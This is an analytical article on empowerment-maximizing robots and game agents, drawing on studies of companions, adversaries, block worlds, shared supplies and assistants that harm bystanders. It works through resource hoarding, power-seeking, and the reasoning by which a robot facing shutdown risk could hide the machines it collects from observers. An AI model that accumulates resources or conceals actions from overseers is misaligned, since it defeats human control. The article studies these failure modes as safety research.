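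*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) makes a similar proposal in active inference, a framework in which agents learn their preferences by maximizing the evidence for their model of the world. A robot that aims to minimize harm to people might learn to protect itself, because it has to exist to prevent harm. The paper cautions that applying such laws beyond toy examples is a long way off.

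The conjecture works only if destroying the robot measurably lowers the person's long-run empowerment, which is not guaranteed. A person in the hundred-square maze, for example, has 6.64 bits at a hundred-step horizon whether or not a robot helps her. The robot's survival would affect her empowerment only if it gave her outcomes that she could not otherwise reach and that her modelled sensors could detect. Making the sensors as rich as possible would not solve this. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that could sense every action it had ever taken could distinguish every sequence of actions, so its empowerment would again be the same everywhere.

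Chance can also shrink the differences in empowerment between states. Jung and his co-authors give a numerical example of a world with three states and two actions. At two steps, one state gives the agent the equivalent of 2.17 distinct outcomes and another gives it 2, a difference of about 0.12 bits. By five steps the figures are 2.02 and 2, a difference of about 0.01 bits. The order of the two states also depends on the horizon, since at one step the first has only 1.71. If the benefits of keeping a robot intact are spread over months, such a calculation may barely reflect them. It is also hard to compute. Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that the main reason for not yet putting the model on a real robot was the difficulty of calculating channel capacity far ahead in a rich environment.

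A longer horizon would affect the robot's treatment of people as well as its care for itself. A robot that maximized a person's options over twenty years might, by its own calculation, have good reason to take some away from her today. Salge and Polani compare this to environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to limit damage later.

If the conjecture is right, the robot's own empowerment belongs in the design only as a short-term proxy for the person's future empowerment. The proxy is reasonable for charging a battery or avoiding a fall. It gets worse as the robot accumulates machines, because the robot is rewarded for the 1,024th machine whether or not that machine will ever be useful to anyone. A robot with only a long-horizon human term might still collect machines, but it would do so because they widened the person's options, and taking the pump that supplies her water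 would count as a loss.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI (2026)* explores an objective built on human power. Leaving out the robot's term does not remove the ties, however, so the robot still needs a way to choose among tied actions. If the storeroom robot chose at random, it would acquire a machine on about a third of its steps. A rule to wait whenever actions tie would stop it from collecting anything. But Salge and Polani warn that stopping is not always safe, because a robot may be performing a vital function when the tie occurs.

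## The game companion that looks two moves ahead

Guarding a player in a computer game is one such function, and Guckelsberger and colleagues found that a tie could stop their companion from doing it. Distance caused the ties in the laser room, but here the companion could be close to the player with a clear shot at her attacker. Under its model, her empowerment was still the same whether or not it fired, because the harm would only limit her some turns later.

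### The game and the rule

The game takes place in a small dungeon of rooms and corridors, where the player has to reach a goal. In each round the player acts first, then the companion, then the enemies. Every character has health points and can take one step, shoot or stand idle. A shot hits only a character within range in the direction the shooter faces. The enemies always shoot at or chase the nearest character who isn't an enemy.

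The player senses her own position, direction and health, any characters within two cells, and whether the game is still running, won or lost. The companion's sensor is similar but leaves out the state of the game. Neither can sense the other's health, so a companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have no reason to protect her.

The companion therefore maximizes the weighted sum from the hall example:

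$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\left(0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^P\mid a]+0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^T\mid a]+0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^C\mid a]\right)$$

$\mathcal{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathcal{E}^C$ is the companion's own. $\mathcal{E}^T$ is transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, which rewards the companion for staying where it can affect the player. Salge and Polani later preferred the opposite direction. For each of its possible actions, the companion predicts how the enemies will respond and computes the player's empowerment at her next turn. It then averages over everything she might do and computes the other two terms at its own next turn. All three calculations use a two-step horizon by default.

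The evidence from this game is qualitative. Guckelsberger and his co-authors designed scenarios around three duties (protecting the player, supporting her and staying alive) and checked whether the companion fulfilled them. They provide shaded maps of the empowerment values and videos of the behaviour, but no success rates over many games or comparisons with other companions.

In one scenario, an enemy is about to kill the player. The companion shoots the enemy as long as the player's weight is above zero, whatever the other two weights are. In another, the player leaves through a narrow corridor, where the companion's own empowerment is low because it can't step sideways. The companion follows her only if the transfer weight is at least 0.3.

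Without the transfer term, the two characters would tend to move apart, since each takes up floor that the other could use. The companion's own empowerment term also made it flee from the player in some positions, because it treated all her actions as equally likely, including shooting it. The designers corrected this by removing from its predictions any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero.

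### Why the companion ignored a wounded player

The companion protected the player only when its lookahead was larger than her remaining health. With the default lookahead of two, it protected her only when she had one health point left.

Suppose the player has five health points and an enemy takes one each turn. She can walk and shoot just as well with four points as with five, and she would still be alive two steps later either way. If nothing else differs, her two-step empowerment is the same whether the companion shoots the enemy or lets the enemy shoot her. The same is true next turn, when the choice is between four points and three.

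The companion's choice matters a great deal to her, but her empowerment does not reflect this here because the calculation stops before her death, which would reduce it to zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues trace this to a convention of video games. A game character often performs perfectly until its health reaches zero, whereas an injured animal usually loses some of its ability to act.

A longer lookahead would fix the problem in principle. To protect a player with five health points, the companion would have to look six steps ahead. With six actions per step (four moves, a shot and standing idle), it would have to consider 46,656 action sequences instead of 36, even before accounting for how anyone responds. The designers also worried that looking so far ahead could make the companion overcautious. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) identifies this growth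 in computation as a main drawback of empowerment in games, and adapts a tree-search method to approximate the calculation.

### Making health affect ability

Guckelsberger and his co-authors chose to make health count immediately. Under their repair, a character's action works as usual with probability

$$\gamma=\frac{h}{h_{\max}}$$

where $h$ is the character's current health and $h_{\max}$ its maximum. Otherwise the action has the same effect as standing idle. An action of a player with four points out of five therefore fails one time in five.

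Suppose the player can stand still or move to one of four free neighbouring cells, the model includes only her position as sensor input, and the companion looks one step ahead. At full health, her five actions reliably lead to five different cells, so her empowerment is 2.32 bits. At lower health, her moves sometimes fail. If she is still in her original cell, she may have chosen to stand still or tried to move and failed, so her position carries less information about her action. The table gives her empowerment at each level of health.

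| Health | Chance that an action works | Empowerment without the repair (bits) | Empowerment with the repair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 2.32 | 1.65 |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 2.32 | 1.20 |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 2.32 | 0.80 |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 2.32 | 0.40 |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the companion shoots the enemy, the player keeps five points and 2.32 bits. If it doesn't, she drops to four points and 1.65 bits. The 0.67-bit difference breaks the tie, although the companion still looks only one step ahead. The first hit already makes her next action less reliable, so the companion doesn't need to predict her death.

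In the game, the repaired companion protected the player from injury as well as death. The designers describe the repair as a heuristic for a companion that looks too few moves ahead, and say that supportive behaviour does not depend on it.

If the game lets a wounded player walk normally, a companion that uses the repair has a false model of her. That model is still useful because low health is a sign that she may soon lose all her options, but the designer had to know that health was the right sign to use. The same repair would not help with the crate ten steps away in the hall, because nothing about the person gets worse when the robot puts it there. A designer would need a separate warning sign for her savings, or for a door she will need next week, and a separate rule linking that sign to what she can do now.

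### Ranking the player first

Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed a strict order as an alternative to these weights, with transfer empowerment second and the companion's own empowerment last. They argued that protecting both the player and the companion follows from supporting the player. They did not report testing this order.

In the unrepaired scenario, ranking the player's empowerment first would presumably not protect her while her health is at or above the lookahead. Shooting the enemy and letting it fire would give her the same empowerment, so both actions would be in the tie set and the transfer term would decide next.

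The transfer term might even favour leaving the enemy alive. While the enemy is shooting, the companion can affect the player's next health reading by stepping into the line of fire or staying out of it, and killing the enemy would remove that influence. Whether this matters depends on what else the companion could do to the player's sensors from the same position, so this inference is weaker than the one about the tie.

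If the transfer term were also tied, the companion's own empowerment would determine its move. On the published maps, that empowerment is lowest at the edges of rooms and in the corridor, so the companion would probably walk towards the middle of the room while the enemy kept firing. It would neglect the player but not hoard anything, because the game gives it nothing to collect.

The repaired ranking would cause the opposite problem. In the last scenario, separate enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. When the player would only be injured, the weighted companion escapes first, letting her be injured, and then kills her attacker before it can kill her. When she has one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save her. Under the ranking, any loss of her empowerment would outweigh the companion's survival, so it would probably sacrifice itself in the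 first case too, unless its death also reduced her options within two steps. Salge and Polani's objection to strict priority is about trades like this.

### Ammunition and other shared resources

A shared supply of health packs or ammunition would have made the game a closer test of hoarding, but Guckelsberger and his co-authors left those items to future work, along with traps and door openers.

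Under their rule, a third bullet adds nothing to a character's two-step empowerment, because the character can fire at most two shots in two steps. If the player had ten bullets, the companion could take eight without changing her empowerment. But it would have no reason to take more than two, since extra bullets would not raise its own. In the storeroom, by contrast, each machine had its own switch and added a new outcome even at a horizon of one step.

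If the companion looked ten moves ahead, taking even one of the player's ten bullets would reduce her options, so a strict ranking would rule it out. The companion would also gain from collecting up to ten unclaimed bullets, instead of only two. A longer lookahead therefore protects more of a person's supplies, but it also gives a robot reason to stockpile more of its own.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turned the companion into an adversary. It kept the weighted sum but made the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The default weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, and the lookahead was three. The reported results were again qualitative observations and videos.

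This game included a shared resource, a floor tile that restores health. The designers put it in the middle of a platform surrounded by lava and let both characters push and strike each other. When the adversary's health was nearly gone, it took over the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. A map of the adversary's own empowerment at half health shows a strong peak around the tile. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a self-empowerment term can drive an agent to compete for a resource, but it is weak evidence about a robot that puts a person first, because this adversary also gained from harming the player. The adversary also could not stockpile anything, since its health had a maximum.

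In another version, the adversary could push the player into the lava and could also heal her. It pushed her in, then healed her just enough to keep her alive but too weak to get back to the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that the adversary could still control the player while she was alive, which raised its own empowerment. When they lowered the weight on the self-empowerment term, the adversary let her die.

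The abstract of Guckelsberger's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, describes two follow-up qualitative studies of the same kind, one of companions and one of adversaries. It mentions neither a ranked policy nor a contested supply of ammunition, so what a companion with strict priorities would do with shared ammunition is still an inference from the definitions.

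### How long should the horizon be?

A short horizon can hide harm, and it can also lead a helper to obstruct the agent it is meant to help. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to maximize its estimate of another agent's choices in a small grid world. One corner of the grid lay at the end of a narrow hallway, where the other agent would have few choices for a while. With a short horizon and a high weight on later choices, the helper stood permanently in front of the hallway to keep the other agent out. A suitable horizon and weight prevented this. In a grid that small, a horizon of 12 steps was equivalent to an infinite one, so looking far enough ahead was easy.

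Jacob Cannell cited this experiment in a 2022 post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that a safe AI could simply maximize human empowerment over a long horizon. People want different things, but money, health, knowledge and influence help with nearly all of them. Cannell concludes that, over long enough periods, the best plan for a person's empowerment and the best plan for her actual goals become almost the same. In the comments he wrote the claim as

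$$\lim_{\beta\to1} f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^tP(w_t)\right)\approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^tV(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $V$ measures how much the person values that state, and $P$ measures her power in it. The function $f$ turns a total score into a plan. The discount factor $\beta$ is the weight on each step relative to the step before, so when $\beta$ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

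*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a narrower result that partly supports the idea. Over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average-case reward. The proof assumes that her behaviour covers the possible states of the world evenly, and that with unlimited time she could reach all of them. The second assumption excludes irreversible losses, such as a crate that nobody can move. The bound also covers only the average case, so an assistant could still obstruct something that a particular person wants.

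Several commenters on Cannell's post thought that a long horizon would cause such obstruction. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. Another commenter argued that a short horizon would make the AI myopic, while a long one would lead it to keep the person from ever spending her money. A fixed horizon in between would produce odd behaviour around the cutoff date, and one that changed with the situation would be hard to design. The same commenter pointed out that people often want to give up options to commit to something, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester has herself tied to a tree.

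This commenter also cited an experiment in which a software copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the weight on human empowerment was too high, the copilot hovered and would not land. Cannell replied that hovering maximizes only short-term empowerment, and that a far-sighted copilot would land if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead of her after landing. The reply seems right for this case, because running out of fuel would destroy nearly all her options. It doesn't answer the complaint about money, since a person who never spends her savings does not lose options in the same way.

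Cannell conceded that a long horizon favours saving over spending. He suggested that if this became a problem, a designer could match the AI's discount rate to the human's, so that the AI would give up some long-term options for short-term ones. He added that doing this too much would make the AI's plans diverge from what the person wants. His title says "almost" because he also proposed a learned model of human values to handle the person's short-term wishes, which he thought would be much easier to build than a model of their long-term values.

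Matching the AI's discount rate to the person's works for some purchases. Suppose a person has 3 bits of empowerment every month if she saves. A rail pass would give her 4 bits this month but leave her with 2.9 bits in every later month, because she has less money. The pass gains her 1 bit now and loses her a discounted total of $0.1\beta/(1-\beta)$ bits in later months, where $\beta$ is the monthly discount factor. If the AI's $\beta$ is 0.99, the loss is 9.9 bits and it opposes the purchase. If its $\beta$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.4 bits and it supports the purchase. If the person discounts the future at the same rate as the AI, they agree on whether she should buy the pass.

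It doesn't work for an expensive meal that she eats alone at home, which is Cannell's example of trading empowerment for pleasure. Suppose the meal leaves her options this month unchanged and reduces them by 0.01 bits in every later month. The total loss is 0.99 bits with a $\beta$ of 0.99 and 0.04 bits with a $\beta$ of 0.8. Nothing offsets it, because her enjoyment isn't part of the calculation. Under strict priority, an AI that could affect the purchase would have to discourage it even for 0.04 bits. The loss disappears only if $\beta$ is zero, and then the AI is indifferent to everything that happens to her after this month.

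Cannell reduces the number of such cases by replying that most spending converts one type of empowerment into another. Dinner with friends costs money but strengthens friendships, which may give her more options later. For the remaining cases he has to rely on the learned model of her values. The designer then needs to find out what she wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Lowering $\beta$ to match an impatient person also moves the AI away from the limit where his convergence claim applies.

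A long horizon would not necessarily stop an AI from accumulating resources either. Cannell accepts that an AI working only for human empowerment would at first seek power for itself, and expects that it would do best to spend its early effort on improving itself. He thinks its early plans would look much like a selfish AI's, and that people would find it very difficult to tell the two apart by what they say or do. If so, someone watching the machines pile up in the storeroom would struggle to tell whether the robot was collecting them for the person or for itself. Cannell suggests testing such systems in simulated worlds, where their behaviour might diverge sooner.

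## Simulated agents that pursue only their own empowerment

When human empowerment is flat, the robot acts as if its only goal were its own empowerment. In 2014, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire published two experiments with simulated agents that had only this goal. In one, a single agent could rearrange the blocks of its world. In the other, three agents lived off a shared supply. Neither experiment includes a person, so they show what the second half of the ranked rule does without the first.

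### An agent that rearranges its world

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, loosely based on the game Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions. It can step in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry only one block at a time. Salge, Glackin and Polani computed its empowerment fifteen steps ahead and counted only the places where it could end up. Twelve actions over fifteen steps give about 15 quadrillion sequences, so they sampled 1,000 at random for each action the agent was considering.

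The first experiment compared three agents with different bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down, then stacked the blocks into a staircase to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, dug down through the middle and destroyed the blocks it removed. An agent that couldn't climb mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole.

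The experimenters then calculated how much empowerment each finished world would give to an agent with a different body. The climber's world gave less to the other two, and the flyer's world also suited the others badly. An agent with a body like the climber's could have used the staircase at once. Similarly, a robot that shares a building with a person could reduce her options by rebuilding the place for its own body, even if it kept nothing for itself. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the experimenters swapped the bodies in a calculation and never put two agents in the same world.

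In two further experiments, Salge, Glackin and Polani added lava, which kills an agent standing next to it. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of its world, the agent usually laid a block across the stream and crossed. When lava spread from one corner, the agents built islands, dug caves or dammed the flow, and none died in about 50 runs. They avoided death without a separate penalty for it. Salge and Polani later wanted the term for the robot's own empowerment to have the same effect.

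The building also stopped. In a typical run, the climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the climber mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. The flyer often left blocks standing in the corners, because clearing them would have gained it too little empowerment to make up for leaving the middle.

### Agents that share a supply

In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) gave three agents a shared supply capped at 12 units. On its turn, an agent either consumes two units or idles. Consuming makes it satisfied. If it idles, or finds fewer than two units left, it drops from satisfied to in need, or from in need to dead. All three agents start in need, so to survive, each must consume on its first turn and at least every second turn after that. An agent senses only its own condition and the level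 of the supply.

To compute its empowerment, an agent has to predict what the others will take. The experimenters started all the agents with one of two expectations, either that the others would consume at every turn or that they would do so half the time. The agents slowly corrected these expectations when they turned out wrong. The experimenters also varied scarcity, which they defined as

$$S=1-\frac{\text{units available during the run}}{\text{units consumed if no agent ever idles}}$$

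Each run lasted eight rounds, so three agents that never idled would need 48 units. There were 21,600 runs, 50 for each combination of 27 levels of scarcity, eight horizons and two expectations. The table shows the behaviour Guckelsberger and Polani found at three levels of scarcity.

| Scarcity | Expected behaviour of the others | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always consume | Consumes at every turn, if it looks at least two turns ahead |
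| 0 | Consume half the time | Mostly consumes, but is undecided when the supply is high |
| 0.25 | Always consume | Tries to keep the supply high |
| 0.25 | Consume half the time | Consumes when the supply is high and saves when it is low |
| 0.75 | Always consume | Is often undecided, even between living and dying |
| 0.75 | Consume half the time | Consumes only as often as it must, if it looks more than three turns ahead |

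At zero scarcity, the agents consumed greedily to keep the supply below its maximum of 12 units, not to build up a stock. The supply grew by six units a round, and each agent expected the other two to take four in total. An agent could therefore hold the supply steady by consuming or let it rise by idling, but could not lower it. Once the supply reached 12 units, it would stay there whatever the agent did. The agent had more possible outcomes when the supply was lower, so it consumed at every turn.

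At a scarcity of 0.25, the supply grew by only three units a round, fewer than the four the agent expected the others to take. The level could now only fall, so the agent could reach more levels from a fuller supply, and saving increased its empowerment. Agents that expected the others to hold back half the time saved only when the supply fell below a threshold, which was higher for agents with longer horizons.

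At a scarcity of 0.75, the supply did not grow. Suppose an agent is in need, six units are left, and it expects the others to consume at every turn. If it consumes, it survives, but the others will take the remaining four units, and neither of its actions will make any difference on its next turn. If it idles, it dies. With a one-step horizon, its empowerment is zero in both cases, so it chooses at random between consuming and idling.

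A longer horizon could make this worse. When agents with this expectation looked six turns ahead, their empowerment was zero in every possible state. Agents that expected the others to hold back could still reach 0.64 bits. They also survived through the first four rounds at much higher rates when scarcity was above 0.47, although the difference was small by the end of the run. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent could survive. For a robot with ranked goals, the result means that its own empowerment can be flat too, in which case neither term gives it a reason to preserve itself.

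The sparing agents left more for the others, but only because an empty supply would have cost them options of their own. They couldn't push the others away or store units privately, so the experiment does not show whether they would have. Salge and colleagues' survey describes work by Capdepuy and others on agents that each maximize their own empowerment. In some scenarios, one agent can gain only at another's expense, while in others selfish behaviour leaves all of them with high empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) still lists when such agents cooperate or conflict as a question for future research.

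### When accumulation stops

Both 2014 experiments set a maximum on an agent's empowerment that building or saving could not raise. The first block world had 72 locations, so an agent that sensed only its location could have at most 6.17 bits. An agent in the shared-supply experiment could sense three conditions of its own and 13 supply levels, or 39 combinations, which limited it to 5.29 bits.

Tiomkin and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops accumulating once it no longer needs to. Their controller's only goal was to maximize its empowerment over the next half second. Its motor was too weak to lift a pendulum directly, so it swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. It drove the motor at full torque for about 13 seconds, until the pendulum was almost upright. Empowerment was highest there, and the controller then used only very small torques to keep the pendulum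 from falling.

The robot in the storeroom has no such stopping point, because it can both switch and sense every machine it collects. If its sensor could register only ten switches, an eleventh machine would not raise its one-step empowerment above 3.46 bits.

Even then, the ceiling would only remove the reason to collect more machines. Acquiring another would score the same as waiting, so a robot that broke ties at random, as the block-world agents did, would still acquire some.

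The agents in the two 2014 experiments could not add to their own sensors or actuators. Salge, Glackin and Polani came closest to this in a proposal for future work, which drew on a robot other researchers had built that could reshape its own tool with hot-melt adhesive to get better at scooping water. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggested motivating such a robot by empowerment, so that it would modify itself to have more influence on its world in general. Unbounded accumulation therefore follows from the formula under certain conditions, but these experiments did not test it.

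### Why diminishing returns are not enough

In a world without chance, the logarithm in the formula has no effect on what the robot chooses. A robot that maximizes $\log_2(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of machines it has, ranks its actions in the same order as one that maximizes $m+1$, so diminishing returns did not stop the robot in the storeroom. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would hide the gain from one more machine only somewhere beyond a hundred trillion machines, far more than the storeroom holds.

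Even a ceiling on the robot's total empowerment may not stop it. Tiomkin and colleagues derive a formula for an agent whose actions have only small effects:

$$\mathcal{C}=\max_{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k=P}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i)$$

Here $P$ is the total power the agent can use for its actions, $\sigma_i$ is the share it uses for the $i$-th independent way of affecting the world, and $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the world responds. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives the result in bits.

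Suppose each machine gives the robot one such way of affecting the world, all machines respond equally strongly, and $\rho P=10$. The robot maximizes its empowerment by dividing its power equally among its $k$ machines, which gives it $\frac{k}{2}\log_2(1+10/k)$ bits. Its empowerment is 1.73 bits with one machine, 5 bits with ten and 6.88 bits with a hundred. Every additional machine raises this value, but it can never exceed 7.21 bits. A robot that used it to break ties would keep collecting machines forever, even though its empowerment was bounded.

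If the robot could also increase its power supply, its empowerment would have no ceiling. With a single machine, each doubling of $P$ would eventually add about half a bit. A fixed power supply therefore limits the robot's empowerment but not the number of machines it takes.

### Costs, breakdowns and people

Even a small penalty per item can stop an agent from accumulating more. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sets of sensors to maximize an agent's empowerment and subtracted a slight penalty for each sensor, so a sensor was worth having only if it added more empowerment than the penalty removed. In the storeroom, the $m$-th machine adds about $1.44/m$ bits, so a penalty of $c$ bits per machine stops the robot at roughly $1.44/c$ machines. If the designer sets the penalty ten times too low, the robot collects about ten times too many machines. Empowerment itself includes no such penalty, so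 upkeep would affect the robot's choice only if it used up actions or if neglecting it broke machines within the horizon.

Noise slows accumulation but usually does not stop it. Suppose the robot's sensor misreads one flip in ten and reports some other setting at random. Each doubling of the robot's stock of machines then adds about 0.9 bits of empowerment instead of 1. Noise would stop the accumulation only if each new machine made the rest less reliable.

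Breakdowns can limit how many machines the robot accumulates, but they can also give it a reason to accumulate them. If one machine in a hundred breaks at every step and the robot can acquire only one per step, its stock levels off at about a hundred, although it never stops acquiring. Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no bottle to open, and answer that it is good to be prepared. A second identical corkscrew adds nothing if nothing breaks, but it is useful as a spare if the first can fail. If a tool gives the robot one bit of empowerment and has a 10% chance of failing before the next step, a first spare raises its expected empowerment from 0.9 to 0.99 bits, and a second raises it to 0.999. Each further spare adds a tenth as much as the one before, which is still enough to break a tie.

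The risk of being switched off is a stronger brake. Suppose every acquisition carries a 1% chance that someone notices and shuts the robot down for good, while waiting is safe. The robot will acquire another machine only if

$$0.99\,\log_2(m+2)>\log_2(m+1)$$

This holds until the robot has 28 machines. Diminishing returns matter here because the robot weighs a small gain against the loss of everything it has. A robot that maximized the number of outcomes instead of its logarithm would continue until it had 99 machines.

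The brake works only if the robot's model includes the risk. A robot that knows about the risk also has a reason to reduce it, for example by collecting machines where nobody is looking. If hiding the machines leaves the person's measured empowerment unchanged, strict priority allows the robot to hide them.

People can also limit accumulation by being unpredictable. Salge, Glackin and Polani cite earlier work in which unpredictable agents added noise, which lowered the empowerment of an agent that interacted with them. Suppose people keep using a machine the robot has acquired, and there is an even chance that someone flips the machine's switch after the robot acts but before it reads its sensor. The reading then carries no information about what the robot did, so the machine adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. The robot has no reason to take machines that people will keep using, unless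 it can lock them away. Whether it may lock them away depends, again, on what the human term measures.

### Greedy choices and long plans

In both 2014 experiments, the agents were greedy, comparing only the states one action away. This is easy to miss in the block world, because the empowerment of each state was calculated fifteen steps ahead. The agent picked up a block because holding one gave it more options, and it later put the block over the lava for the same reason. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that an observer might think the agent was trying to reach the other side, although it never planned the whole crossing.

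A greedy agent can get stuck where every available action would lower its empowerment, even if a much better state is a few steps away. When lava spread across the block world, the agent most often ended up on an island, sometimes a single block, and did nothing. Agents that dug caves ended up with more room to move, but their empowerment was briefly very low after they dropped underground. Random errors in the empowerment estimates can lead an agent through such a dip, but not reliably.

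A robot that plans ahead can accept a temporary loss of empowerment. Suppose the storeroom robot has three machines and can trade two of them for 62 others that will arrive ten steps later. The trade immediately lowers its empowerment from 2 bits to 1, so a greedy robot with a one-step horizon refuses. A robot that chooses its plan by the empowerment it will have after ten steps accepts, because it will then have 63 machines and 6 bits.

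Small simulations may therefore understate what a capable AI system would do with the same drive. Such a system could plan around a temporary loss, and it might add sensors and actuators its designers did not anticipate. But the simulations are not evidence that capable systems have this drive, because the experimenters wrote it in as the only goal. The block-world agents also had a perfect model of a world with at most 168 locations. An AI system trained in another way might lack this drive or have many other goals that compete with it.

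Planning can also make a robot more restrained. In the shared-supply experiment, some agents with longer horizons began saving earlier, and a planning robot could likewise foresee a shortage or a shutdown. If the designer gave a person's empowerment strict priority at every step of the plan, the robot could also account for more of its effects on her. It would then choose a plan that never blocked her doorway over one that blocked it on the seventh step. If the designer compared her empowerment only after the first step, the two plans would tie, and the robot would choose the one that left it with more machines.

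## Assistants trained to empower one person

Other researchers have trained assistants on only the human half of the ranked rule. This objective rewards an assistant for increasing one person's empowerment and has no term for the assistant's own, so it gives the assistant no reason to collect machines for itself. The assistant can still harm other people who share its world, because its objective counts only one person's options.

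In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this harm in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds. Each world contains an assistant, a user it should help, and a bystander its objective leaves out. The two people are simulated agents that earn a reward for reaching a goal square, though in some worlds they must touch a key first. They do not compete, since both can stand on the same goal square at once and neither's reward depends on the other's.

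### How the bystander loses

The experimenters first trained the two people to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The assistant's reward was a measure of the user's options, and the assistant did not know either person's goal.

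They tried four such measures. The first was effective empowerment, which they estimated as if the user moved at random. The second was the spread of the places where she could end up, which *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) had proposed as a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. The other two were the number of states she could reach and the entropy of her future state. The bystander lost empowerment under all four measures, in each of four example worlds that gave the assistant different abilities.

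| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk, push and pull boxes | It pushed a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in, and never pulled the box back |
| Walk and push boxes | It helped the user less, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box without having a body | The bystander again lost empowerment |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

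Taking away the assistant's ability to pull boxes reduced the help it gave but left the harm roughly the same, though a designer might expect an assistant with fewer abilities to be safer. Without that ability, the assistant could also make changes it was unable to undo.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the key and the goals. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose over training while the bystander's fell. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so a conflict over one square does not explain it.

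This count includes any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so it measures how common the losses were, not how severe. In the hallway world, the bystander's reward also fell. A dozen freezes could cover 48 of an episode's 50 steps. But the experimenters designed the layouts by hand, with a hallway that only one agent could pass through at a time, and they started the user trapped in a corner to sharpen the contrast. They write that, of these two features, only the bottleneck is strictly necessary. The figure of 106 out of 110 therefore doesn't predict how often such losses would occur in a home or a hospital.

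### A loss the human term does not measure

In the hallway world, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. An invented example shows why its objective did not favour stepping aside. Suppose the user is stuck on one corner cell, and the bystander is in a long corridor one cell wide. The assistant looks two steps ahead and compares three actions.

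| Assistant's action | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Push the box into the corridor, next to the bystander | 2.58 | 1.58 | 4.17 |
| Step aside | 2.58 | 2.32 | 4.91 |

An assistant that maximizes only the user's empowerment scores pushing the box and stepping aside equally. The bystander's loss of 0.74 bits does not affect its choice, because its objective leaves out the bystander's empowerment. Adding a term for the robot's own empowerment would break the tie, but the assistant would still ignore the bystander's loss. The storeroom robot would likewise ignore the loss to a second person who depended on the pumps it was collecting.

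Ties of this kind are more likely when the user's score has a low ceiling. The formula in *When Empowerment Disempowers* covers whole sequences of moves, but the procedure in its appendix varies only the user's first move and then has everyone walk at random. With four possible moves, her score can't exceed 2 bits at any horizon. On an open floor with nobody nearby, it would be 2 bits at one step, falling to 1 bit at two steps and 0.62 bits at three, because her later random steps obscure the effect of the first. Once she is in the open, the assistant can do little to raise her score, and most of what it does elsewhere in the grid will leave the score unchanged.

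Unlike the harm in the storeroom, this harm came from pursuing one person's empowerment. These assistants had no self-empowerment term. The freezing world may not have involved a tie. The user's empowerment rose along with the use of freezing, probably because people cannot walk through each other and a frozen bystander gets in her way more predictably. If freezing him gives her even slightly more options than any other action does, an assistant that gives her strict priority must freeze him.

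### Adding the bystander to the objective

To address this, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. They took the idea from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which used it to make groups of learning agents more responsive to one another. In the hypothetical case above, the sum is highest when the assistant steps aside.

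The remedy worked better than the experimenters had predicted. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander had significantly more empowerment and reward than with the original assistant. The share of layouts in which the bystander's empowerment rose during training is unclear, because the main text gives 52% and the appendix gives 51 layouts, or 48%. Where it rose, it ended 2.08% above the level with a randomly acting assistant. In the other layouts it ended 0.59% below that level, a difference that was not statistically significant.

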